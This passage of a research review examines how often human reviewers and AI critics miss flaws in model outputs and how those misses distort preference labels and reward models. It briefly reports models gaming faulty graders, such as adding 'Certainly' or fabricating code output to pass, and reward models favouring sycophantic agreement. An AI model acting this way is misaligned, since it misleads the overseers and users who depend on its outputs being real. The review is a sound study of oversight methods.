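The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. To find problems where people struggled to tell the two programs apart, they had to use ones that the model rarely solved, and it needed many attempts to produce one correct solution. The critic got only one attempt to explain what was wrong with each program. In the rough model above, $c$ was close to zero. A critic asked to find flaws may also have invented some in the correct program, which would give contractors a reason to reject it.

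This explanation is plausible, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test it by giving the critic much more computing power. They used an early critic about the size of GPT-4, without the search method, so the result doesn't show how well a 2026 critic would do. Later work at OpenAI by Trębacz and colleagues gives the explanation some support. They varied how much computation their reviewer could use on code with known issues. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even with little computation, but its performance fell more with reduced computation on code written by OpenAI's own model than on code written by people. Bugs in model-written code may take a similar model longer to find.

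The contractors couldn't run the programs, so they had to work out by hand whether a complaint about a difficult algorithm was true. They might have found the same critiques more useful if they had been able to run the code.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

How a critic presents its findings affects whether people can tell when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, on sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence.

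Workers who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of the sentences correctly when it was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. But they did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Workers who saw only the search results and quoted evidence judged 79.3% correctly when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). These figures cover both accurate and inaccurate sentences, so they aren't catch rates.

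Of the nine kinds of help, only the evidence alone improved overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, the chance of at least one result that extreme by luck alone could be as high as 19%, so this would be weak evidence on its own. A follow-up with more ratings also gave good results. Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and the workers' majority verdict elsewhere:

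| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unassisted workers, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted workers on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted workers on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

Some of the last gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted figure came from the first round, while the follow-up was open to workers from earlier rounds. In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, combined accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted workers, and the evidence no longer helped measurably. Showing workers the full output with the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A company that tests a critic on new raters could therefore measure a benefit that disappears, or reverses, as the raters gain experience.

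Evidence doesn't always keep people from accepting a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their studies, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other, participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when its own answer was wrong, but no better overall.

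Results were more encouraging for court documents. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people with an AI assistant that cited the documents were more accurate and faster than those without it. They raised fewer false alarms relative to their correct findings, and there was no evidence that they missed more. The assistant may have worked so well because reviewers could quickly check the pages it cited.

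### Do people still add anything to a strong critic?

Across 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues that Recchia and colleagues cite. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, then as critics get stronger, there will be fewer tasks on which a person improves the result simply by looking at the AI's output and deciding.

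Code review provides more direct evidence of what people and AI reviewers each catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects in which people had eventually found a bug. It counted a bug as caught if it was among the reviewer's top five comments. The best system used Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

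| When people had found the bug | AI catch rate | AI miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| During review, before the project accepted the change | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| After the project had accepted the change | 64.2% | 35.8% |

The bottom row shows what AI could add to human review, since the AI system pointed out nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past whatever review the project did. The top row shows what people could add to the AI, which missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Neither row gives a human miss rate, because nobody knows how many bugs people and the AI both missed. The scores also don't count false alarms, and the only check on them is the limit of five comments.

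People's advantage on such bugs may not last. Across both groups, the best system's catch rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. The rate was much lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. A programmer who has worked on that project for years may already have that knowledge.

People and AI reviewers may also notice different kinds of problems. In one example from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of scientific papers, four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws in a paper. An AI reviewer also listed 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the human reviewers' points concerned the design of the experiments, while the AI reviewer said more about the limits of the method. The example covers only one paper, so it mainly shows that such a split is possible.

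*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would raise accuracy to 78.0%, but that would require people to keep their correct answers after seeing that the AI disagreed.

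That potential gain is probably overstated, because some of the people's correct answers were lucky. People were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but guessing on a question with two possible answers would be right half the time. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of settings for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Even with the best method for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below using whichever of the two was better overall for every question. The more successful combination in the study by Jain and colleagues relied on a fact-checker whose confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong.

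AI help also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues showed some people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Other people worked through smaller questions that a Gemini model had mostly answered in advance.

| | Unassisted | Three answers from Sonnet | Questions pre-filled by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
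| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Miss rate on unsafe plans | 10.3% | 18.8% | 15.1% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When judging detailed plans for an AI agent, they missed more of the unsafe plans but recognised more of the safe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups might explain some of the gap. People also saw suggested answers rather than critiques, and a critique that only points out possible problems seems less likely to persuade someone that an unsafe plan is fine.

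People still do parts of a review that AI critics rarely cover. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, over 95% of AI comments were about improving the code or finding defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge about the project. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said human reviewers were concentrating more on whether a change is well designed and does what was intended. But those who used AI review more didn't find it easier to keep up with the number of changes.

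Reviewers could finish their own review before seeing the critic's, so that they still find the flaws they would catch alone. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing something similar. The reviewer would still search the whole program, and the critic could then add what she had missed. This would take at least as much time as unassisted review, though, and she could still drop a correct finding when the critic didn't mention it.

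## Do planted flaws show how often natural ones are missed?

Doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in draft messages to patients. They may miss a different share of the errors that a model makes on its own, because researchers choose which flaws to plant, and that choice affects how hard the flaws are to find. With natural flaws, researchers usually know only about the ones that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest.

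### Bugs that were planted and bugs that someone had caught

McAleese and colleagues faced both problems because they tested critiques on two sets of buggy code from ChatGPT. One set had the planted bugs, which were deliberately subtle, and the other had natural bugs that a rater had already caught in ordinary training data.

People found the planted bugs harder. Their reviews were less often comprehensive (leaving out no clear and severe problem) for code with planted bugs than for code with natural ones. The planted bugs they caught were also more severe on average. Both differences appear only as bars in a chart.

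The two sets also contained different kinds of bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and the version without the search step learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. On natural bugs, this version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between planted and natural bugs a key limitation of their work and suggest training models to plant more realistic ones.

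It's tempting to conclude that the true miss rate for natural bugs lies somewhere between the rates for the two sets. But neither set includes natural bugs that nobody had caught. An invented example shows why this matters. Two equally good reviewers separately check code that contains 100 natural bugs:

| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 32 | 8 | 40 |
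| First reviewer misses | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Each reviewer misses 60% of the bugs. But if a researcher builds a test set from the first reviewer's catches, it will contain only the 40 bugs in the top row, and the second reviewer misses 8 of those, or 20%. If reviewers also missed 50% of a set of planted bugs, the true rate of 60% would be higher than the rate from either test set. The 20% would be accurate only if the bugs the first reviewer caught were no easier to catch than the ones she missed.

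### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural flaws that nobody had caught. They used CriticGPT, again without the search step, to review many ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

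This looks as though the critic helped people find four times as many flaws, but the percentages are shares of different groups. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had complained about, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If each check had started with 1,000 "flawless" answers, the comparison would depend on how often the critic complained:

| Answers in which the critic claims a problem | Problems confirmed with the critique (24%) | Answers marked down without critiques (6%) |
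|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 |

McAleese and colleagues don't report how often the critic claimed a problem, but this version was fairly cautious, so it may not have claimed one very often. The 24% also isn't a fixed property of the training data, because the chance of catching a problem rose when the researchers gave priority to answers whose critiques scored well with the reward model.

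Both percentages probably include disagreements about quality as well as overlooked flaws. Two raters can notice the same weakness and disagree about how much it matters, and a contractor who reads a critique may accept a false complaint. The second raters in the separate check will also have overlooked some flaws.

The re-check is still good evidence that people had approved answers with substantial flaws, since it found hundreds of them. But it doesn't give a miss rate, because that also depends on how many flawed answers the first raters caught. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers rated "flawless" were actually flawed. The raters missed 20% of the flawed answers (60 of 300) if they had correctly marked down another 240, but 60% (60 of 100) if they had marked down only 40.

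### When researchers know the right answer

Researchers can measure a miss rate for natural flaws directly if they first work out which outputs are wrong. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, did this with questions from a website where programmers help each other. They checked ChatGPT's answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. Twelve programmers, nearly all students, then had 20 minutes to rate answers to as many of eight questions as they could. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had got five of the eight wrong.

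The programmers overlooked wrong answers 39% of the time, although they could run the code and search most of the web. They also saw a human answer to each question, and four said they had compared it with the chatbot's. People who see only the chatbot's answer would presumably miss more.

The programmers rated only 56 ChatGPT answers, of which perhaps 35 were wrong, so by chance alone the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Some of GPT-3.5's errors were also crude, such as a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and the ones they still make may well be harder to spot.

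A larger and more recent experiment found a higher miss rate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on *assertions*, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and half of those in the test were incorrect. The programmers missed 51% of the incorrect ones.

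They also rejected 26.1% of the correct assertions, so some of their catches were probably lucky. The correction for false alarms from the study of moral reasoning gives

$$\frac{49.0 - 26.1}{100 - 26.1} \approx 31\%$$

as the share of incorrect assertions in which they really noticed a fault. The corrected miss rate is therefore about 69%.

As with planted bugs, some incorrect assertions were recognised far more often than others. One function returns the elements that two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates, so for the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it requires `[1, 1]` instead of the correct result, `[1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 82% recognised the incorrect assertion for another function. The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced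 ones weren't measurably more accurate.

Miss rates vary widely for natural flaws, as they do for planted ones. Crowd workers missed at least 79% of the factually wrong answers from chatbots that had no special instructions about tone. At the low end, O'Kane and colleagues' figures for dictated clinical notes imply that about 12% of notes with a significant error still had one after review. The tasks and reviewers differ too much for these numbers to show whether natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. But they do suggest that planting the flaws isn't the only reason for the high miss rates in planted-flaw studies.

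Studies of natural flaws have a selection problem too, since researchers need flaws they can identify with confidence. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, argue that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic settings, so they collected natural errors from GPT-4 and Llama 2. Fourteen experts spent 90 hours labelling 900 responses. But Kamoi and colleagues avoided tasks that required expert knowledge or very long texts because their annotators would have struggled to judge the answers, and people presumably miss the most flaws in those tasks.

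Even on a manageable task, one person's list of errors is a poor answer key. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On a scale where 1 means they marked exactly the same passages, their overlap ranged from about 0.1 to 0.34, depending on the summaries and the scoring method. Some of the disagreement may be about where an error begins and ends. But if the first person's marks were the answer key, the second person would appear to miss most of the errors and raise many false alarms.

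### Thirteen misses among twenty doctors

Sampling error is another reason to be careful with these numbers. In the study of patient messages, even the error that doctors caught most often got past 13 of the 20. That is 65%, but another 20 doctors might well have missed the same error 10 or 16 times. A *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate a plausible range for a proportion in a small sample. If $p$ is the observed miss rate, $n$ is the number of reviewers and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range, the interval is

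$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.65$ and $n = 20$, the interval for the true miss rate among doctors like these runs from about 43% to 82%. For the error that 15 doctors missed, it runs from 53% to 89%. The two ranges overlap so much that the study can't show this error was harder to catch than the others.

Each doctor reviewed four flawed drafts, for a total of 80 judgements, and at least 54 of those were misses. Putting $n = 80$ into the formula gives a much narrower range, from 57% to 77%. That range assumes the judgements are independent, but a doctor who skims one draft is likely to skim the next one too. In the extreme case, a doctor who misses one error always misses the other three. Her last three judgements then add no information, so the 80 judgements are only as informative as 20 independent ones.

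The truth is probably somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, a common approximation for the number of independent judgements that the data are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{80}{1 + (4 - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, the 80 judgements are worth about 42, and the range becomes 52% to 80%.

The doctors also all saw the same four errors, so testing more doctors would have given more precise miss rates for those errors but little information about others. If miss rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across errors, the average over four randomly chosen errors has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{4} = 12.5$ points, however many doctors take part.

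A good analysis accounts for both kinds of dependence. Kaufman and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between programmers and between the items they judged. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts, grouped its results by planted error. Its 145 groups are a much better basis than four for conclusions about errors in general.

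### Reviewers who expect mistakes

Even with narrower ranges, an experiment would differ from ordinary work, because participants often expect to find errors and see far more of them than they would at work. This was probably true of the programmers in the studies by Kabir and Kaufman.

The frequency of errors matters because it changes how often an objection turns out to be justified. With the catch and false-alarm rates that Kaufman and colleagues measured, the programmers' objections would be right 65% of the time if half of all assertions were wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, the same programmers would be right in just 9% of their objections:

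$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.490}{0.05 \times 0.490 + 0.95 \times 0.261} \approx 0.09$$

A programmer who finds that ten out of eleven of her objections are unfounded will probably object less often and so miss more real errors. Experiments with many flaws may therefore understate how often people miss them at work.

Planted flaws can also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of scientific papers, uses contradictions that a model wrote and inserted, and warns that unnatural wording may make them easier to recognise than genuine errors. People who checked 50 of these contradictions gave relatively low marks for how well the text flowed, although a contradiction written by a person might disrupt a passage in the same way.

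Another possible giveaway is that a planted flaw often contradicts something else in the text. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the researchers changed a claimed "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" but left the original number in the results. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the two passages. If a model had miscalculated the speed-up, it might well have repeated the wrong number throughout, and the reader would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

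These effects lower the miss rate for planted flaws, while the deliberate difficulty of bugs like OpenAI's raises it. None of these studies measures the opposing effects well enough to show which is larger, so no simple correction can turn a miss rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Planted flaws can still help researchers estimate how many natural flaws remain. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 of these papers, and people confirmed 263, or about 4.4 per paper. Most were minor. These were natural flaws in peer-reviewed work, though in papers by human researchers rather than in model outputs.

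To find out how much the checker overlooked, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If it caught natural mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contained about 438 (263 divided by 0.6), or 7.3 each. Bianchi and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the checker's count is probably an underestimate. They can't calculate how often the peer reviewers missed mistakes, because nobody counted the ones reviewers caught before publication.

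A single miss rate can be misleading if planted flaws have a different mix of types from natural ones. Crowd workers who checked a model's moral reasoning missed an estimated 72% of omissions, 37% of contradictions and 40% of invented details. If the three types were equally common, the overall miss rate would be about 50%. If 80% of the flaws were omissions and the rest were split evenly, it would be about 65%, even though the workers were no worse at finding any one type.

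Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and points out that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. One could estimate this by dividing the number of natural errors found in each category by the catch rate for planted errors of the same type. If reviewers found 40 errors of a type they catch 80% of the time and 5 of a type they catch 10% of the time, there would be about 50 of each. But as Litvak notes, the method fails for errors that no reviewer can catch. The number found and the catch rate would both be zero, and dividing zero by zero gives no estimate.

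## What does a given miss rate do to preference labels and the reward model?

Missing a flaw doesn't always lead to a wrong preference label. Suppose a rater compares two summaries that are equally good except that one contains a flaw. If she catches the flaw, she prefers the sound summary. If she misses it, she may still pick the sound one by luck. If $m$ is her miss rate and $q$ is the probability that she picks the flawed summary after missing the flaw, the label is wrong with probability

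$$e = mq$$

Reviewers of deliberately misleading summaries missed 73% of the intended flaws without help and 55% with a critic's help. Suppose a rater with these miss rates compares pairs in which one summary is flawed, and picks at random whenever she misses the flaw ($q = 0.5$). She then gives the wrong label to 36.5% of the pairs without help and 27.5% with it.

But she may also find the flawed summary more attractive, for example if it confidently gives a wrong date while the other admits the date is uncertain. If she picks the flawed summary 70% of the time after missing the flaw ($q = 0.7$), 51.1% of her unassisted labels are wrong, so on balance they favour the flawed summary. Labels favour the flawed summary whenever $mq$ is above one half. This can't happen if raters catch at least half of the flaws, and at a miss rate of 55%, $q$ would have to be above 0.91. Both values of $q$ used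 here are illustrations, not measurements.

### From labels to scores

Developers usually turn these labels into a reward model with the *Bradley–Terry model*, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

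$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

This is the same curve as the Elo formula for chess players, in different units. During training, the developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible. Let $g$ be the sound summary's score minus the flawed one's, and let $\sigma(g)$ be the probability that the formula gives to a label favouring the sound one. Since a share $1 - e$ of the labels favour it, training looks for the $g$ that maximises

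$$(1 - e)\ln \sigma(g) + e \ln(1 - \sigma(g))$$

The maximum is where $\sigma(g) = 1 - e$, which gives

$$g = \ln\frac{1 - e}{e}$$

| Miss rate | Picks the flawed summary after a miss | Wrong labels | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 50% | 36.5% | 0.55 |
| 55% | 50% | 27.5% | 0.97 |
| 73% | 70% | 51.1% | −0.04 |
| 55% | 70% | 38.5% | 0.47 |

In the third row the gap is negative, so the reward model scores the flawed summary slightly higher. In the other rows it scores the sound summary higher, but other features can outweigh a small gap because the model gives each summary a single overall score. Suppose the neater of two otherwise equal summaries wins 65% of comparisons. The same formula then makes neat formatting worth 0.62. If the effects of formatting and accuracy simply add, a neat summary with the flaw outscores a plain one without it when the gap is 0.55, but not when it is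 0.97.

The Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment imply that the gap between correct answers and answers with major factual errors is 0.38 on this scale for crowd workers and 1.55 for experts. A gap of 0.38 corresponds to about 41% wrong labels, which would fit a miss rate of 81% if $q$ is 0.5, or 58% if $q$ is 0.7.

The calculation also assumes that a rater never forgives a flaw she has caught, and that the 73%, which comes from people who critiqued one summary at a time, holds for people who compare two. It further assumes that the reward model can detect the flaw, because a model that can't distinguish flawed summaries from sound ones will give both the same score however good the labels are.

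### False alarms

So far the rater has never objected to anything that was fine. Suppose instead that she judges each answer separately and wrongly objects to the sound one with probability $f$. She prefers the answer she didn't object to, and tosses a coin if she objected to both or neither. The label is wrong if she accepts the flawed answer and rejects the sound one, and half the time when her verdicts are the same:

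$$e = mf + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[m(1 - f) + (1 - m)f\right] = \frac{m + f}{2}$$

The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested missed 51% of incorrect assertions and rejected 26.1% of correct ones. If they compared pairs of answers with the same error rates, 38.6% of their labels would be wrong, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.47 between sound and flawed answers. If they never rejected sound answers, 25.5% of their labels would be wrong and the gap would be 1.07. Someone who rejected sound answers as often as flawed ones would mislabel half the pairs, and the gap would be zero.

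The same quantity appears in research on automatic graders, which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews. If a grader gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, correct answers score $1 - m - f$ higher on average than incorrect ones. The difference is 0.23 for the programmers' verdicts and would be 1 for perfect verdicts.

### When raters miss the same flaws

An average miss rate of 73% can describe two very different groups of raters. In one, every flaw has a 73% chance of getting past each rater. In the other, raters always catch 27% of the types of flaw and never catch the remaining 73%. If the types are equally common, both groups produce the same share of wrong labels, but the reward models learn different things:

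| | Every flaw missed 73% of the time | 73% of flaw types never caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels if $q = 0.5$ | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Learned gap if $q = 0.5$ | 0.55 for every type | 0 for the types never caught |
| Wrong labels if $q = 0.7$ | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Learned gap if $q = 0.7$ | −0.04 for every type | −0.85 for the types never caught |

(For the types that raters always catch, the formula gives an infinite gap. In practice it would just be large.)

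With random guessing, more labels solve the problem for the first group. A majority of three independent labels would favour the sound summary about 70% of the time, a majority of 25 about 92%, and a majority of 101 more than 99%. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, but training a reward model can pool labels from many pairs with the same kind of flaw.

For the second group, more labels don't help with the flaws that nobody catches. If raters guess, their labels will still average out to no preference, and if they pick the flawed summary 70% of the time, more labels will reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

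Real miss rates probably lie between these extremes. In the experiment with a coding agent, programmers missed 25% of the easiest defect and 92% of the hardest, with an average of 61%. If raters missed bugs at these rates and picked the flawed program 70% of the time after a miss, the learned gap would be 1.55 for the easiest defect and −0.59 for the hardest. The average miss rate would give a gap of 0.29, so a developer who looked only at the average would wrongly expect the reward model to penalise both defects.

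Asking several people to check each pair has the same limitation. If three raters each miss a flaw 73% of the time and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is $0.73^3$, or about 39%. If they miss the same flaws, it is still 73%. How much the label improves also depends on how the raters combine their judgements:

| Three raters, each guessing after a miss | Independent misses | Same misses |
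|---|---|---|
| Nobody catches the flaw | 39% | 73% |
| Wrong label if they vote | 30% | 36.5% |
| Wrong label if one catch settles it | 19% | 36.5% |

In a majority vote among three raters, two who missed a flaw and guessed wrong can outvote the one who saw it. Voting can even produce more wrong labels than using a single rater. If all three miss the same flaws and each then picks the flawed summary 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in 57% of cases, compared with 51% for a single rater.

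Collecting more labels doesn't always help, even when raters miss flaws independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors average out only if they are centred on the right answer. If working conditions push raters in the same direction for a long time, the bias remains even when each person's state varies independently. Their paper is mainly about stress and presents no data, but the same reasoning applies to hurried raters who tend to pick the more polished answer whenever they miss an error.

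*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes splitting labelling errors into parts that come from the item, the rater and everything else. Developers could use this method to find out which kind of misses they have. They would need some pairs whose correct labels they can trust, such as pairs with planted flaws.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) mathematically analyses *sycophancy*, the flaw in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. It shows that, with unlimited labels and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the raters' log-odds, the $\ln$ expression above, favour agreement on average.

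The average gap can favour sound answers even when the reward model prefers the flawed answer for most types of flaw. Suppose there are ten equally common types. For nine of them, 60% of the labels favour the flawed answer, which gives a gap of −0.41 each. For the tenth, only 1% do, which gives a gap of 4.60. The average gap is then about 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. So reward models sometimes favour errors, but raters missing flaws may not be the main reason. Raters may have noticed such errors and still preferred the friendlier reply, or the reward models may have failed to identify the right answer.

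### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much wrong labels hurt a trained model. The researchers trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as correct. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the smaller model on these labels with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's answers after DPO to its answers before.

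When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but not when 50% were.

This pattern agrees with the Bradley–Terry calculation, in which labels carry some information until half of them are wrong. It also suggests that cutting wrong labels from 36.5% to 27.5% in the summary example would bring a moderate improvement. However, that example covers only pairs in which one summary has the flaw. If a fifth of all pairs were like this, the misses would make only about 7% of all labels wrong. A test with 7% random errors would show little damage, even though a reward model trained on labels with these misses would learn only a weak penalty for the flaw.

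Gao and colleagues tried three ways of making labels wrong. They flipped labels at random, made mistakes more likely when the two answers had similar scores, or added random errors to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters more than the type of error. But none of the three represented raters who overlook a particular kind of flaw every time, so this conclusion doesn't cover systematic misses.

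The design would also have hidden systematic misses in the original human data. The large reward model learned from human comparisons, so if people consistently overlooked a flaw, the reward model probably doesn't penalise it either. The experiment would then count a label that favours the flawed answer as correct, and a model that produced more of these flaws wouldn't score lower for it.

The most effective remedy was to keep only the pairs where the large model clearly preferred one answer. This improved the results for the two kinds of error that depended on scores, but not for random flips. It would probably do little against systematic misses, because a model trained on consistently wrong labels is likely to be confident in them.

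Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public data sets and report that reward models held up well until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure is less impressive than it sounds because guessing gets half of the pairs right, so a model whose best accuracy was 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing.

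Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels mostly made the reward models less confident, moving their predictions towards 50%, and less often reversed their preferences. The formula for the learned gap predicts this for random errors. Accuracy doesn't reflect the loss of confidence because it measures only which answer scores higher. Shrinking the gap from 0.97 to 0.55 leaves accuracy unchanged when everything else is equal, but lets the neat formatting from the earlier example outweigh the flaw.

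*AlpacaFarm* (2023) used simulated raters and chose the best of several answers by reward-model score. With 25% of the labels flipped, selecting harder for a high score eventually produced worse answers. Of the shares tested, 25% was the smallest to have this effect.

Newer work still relies heavily on random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of pairs at random as a standard protocol. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) tests its training method with 20% of the labels flipped and reports a loss of 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for ordinary DPO. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes an error rate below one half, which rules out the case where most labels favour the flawed answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes "systematic" errors, but these are equally likely to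 shift a rating up or down, so they tend to cancel out. Resistance to these kinds of error is weak evidence that a method can handle flaws that most people miss.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer, because the chance of a wrong label depends on features of the example, such as length. DPO's accuracy fell sharply as the share of wrong labels rose, and a method that estimated which labels were likely to be wrong did better. Its estimates closely matched the true pattern of errors, but the researchers had created that pattern, and real misses may be much harder to predict.

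*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that text classification models coped fairly well with artificial label errors but not with human ones, because human errors are related to the text and a model can learn them. When the test labels contained similar errors, the models seemed to improve while their true performance fell. A company could be misled in this way if it evaluates its reward model on labels from the same kind of raters who labeled its training data.

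### Random and systematic errors in an automatic grader

The most direct comparison of random and systematic errors comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program replaces the reward model. The program checks the final answer against an answer key, or runs generated code on tests, and rewards the model if the output passes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to the grader.

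Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the models still reached similar final accuracy. Systematic misses did more damage. A grader that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the 50th training step, and improvement stalled.

In another version, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies:

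| Grader | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" case, the model added the word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, but in the "python" case it wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the grader initially accepted very few wrong answers, so its initial miss rate did not reliably predict the outcome.

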